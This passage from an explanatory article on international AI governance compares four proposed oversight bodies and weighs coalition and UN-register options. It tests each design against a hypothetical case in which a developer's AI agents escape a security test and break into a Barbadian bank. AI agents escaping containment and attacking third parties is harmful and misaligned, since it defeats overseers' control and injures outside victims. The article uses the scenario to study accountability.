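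Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent foundation, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands, rather than a UN body. An unfavourable judgement by the foundation would matter only if customers, investors or governments acted on it. They hope that companies will later sign contracts giving outside supervisors the power to halt dangerous work, and that laws will follow.

### One incident under four designs

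Suppose an American developer discloses that its agents escaped from a security test and broke into a bank in Barbados. Suppose also that each design is fully working and that the United States takes part.

| Design | Who could demand the records? | Who would see them? | Who would vote? | What would the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | The American regulator | The regulator, while the organisation reviewed its response | The board, by an undecided rule | Probably whether the United States kept its certificate |
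| Phased agency | The regulator, and perhaps the agency's auditors in later stages | The regulator, auditors and perhaps other members' safety institutes | Unspecified | Perhaps a summary without sensitive details |
| Superintelligence treaty | The technical body, if they concerned a training run | The technical body, the United States and China | The United States and China, each with a veto | Nothing guaranteed by the articles on governance and training |
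| Body that reads answers | Nobody | The body would see only what the company submitted | The five to seven members, by an undecided rule | The company's answers, the judgement and any reply |

The certifying organisation would ask whether the American regulator had acted properly. It might find that the regulator never checked how developers contain their tests. But withdrawing the country's certificate over one incident would disrupt a lot of trade, and most governments would probably refuse to do it. The organisation would need milder penalties, such as the "grey list" of countries with weak controls kept by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering.

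Belfield's agency could usefully compare the company's security promises with what happened during the test, and the safety institutes have people who could understand the records. But Barbados would probably not belong to the agency, so it would have to ask a member government for information.

The superintelligence treaty offers the strongest response but may not cover the most important evidence. Its article on training covers code, data and other documents about a training run, which may not include a security test of a finished model. China could refuse to approve the developer's next monitored run, which would give the company a powerful reason to cooperate. But the United States might suspect China of using the incident to hold back a competitor, and could retaliate against a Chinese developer.

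The body that reviews companies' answers might be the first to inform the public, because it could issue an emergency statement after an incident. It would ask the company who had authorised the test and who could have stopped it, and it could publish any refusal to reply. The bank would not get the agents' logs, but it might learn who was responsible, which could help a Barbadian court or regulator.

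### Starting without Washington or Beijing

Trager and colleagues suggested that a small group of countries could begin and let others join later. The states behind the Call for Control could do this now. President Macron of France suggested a possible penalty in a message to the Bridgetown summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in participating markets. By then, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed that call, according to dpa-AFX. Like any market ban on AI, this would also hurt businesses in the countries that imposed it.

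The article in IPS Journal cites the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force as proof that governments can create institutions quickly. Both began as small groups of mostly rich countries, which made agreement easier. An AI body founded the same way might start within a year or two, but it would again exclude most countries at first.

The UN could take on a narrower job in the meantime. In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that it concentrate on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Oweke notes in the same article that any member state can propose a resolution at any time, without waiting for the 2027 review. He also thinks persuading the US government to trust the UN will be extremely difficult.

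An incident register would depend less on American consent than an inspectorate would. The Assembly could create one by a simple majority, and the victims of an attack could report it even if the developer said nothing. Many attacks would still go unnoticed because low-income countries have only six incident response teams, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to figures Gill cited before the Bridgetown summit. A victim can usually describe only what happened in its own systems, so investigators would still need the developer's records to explain why the agents attacked.
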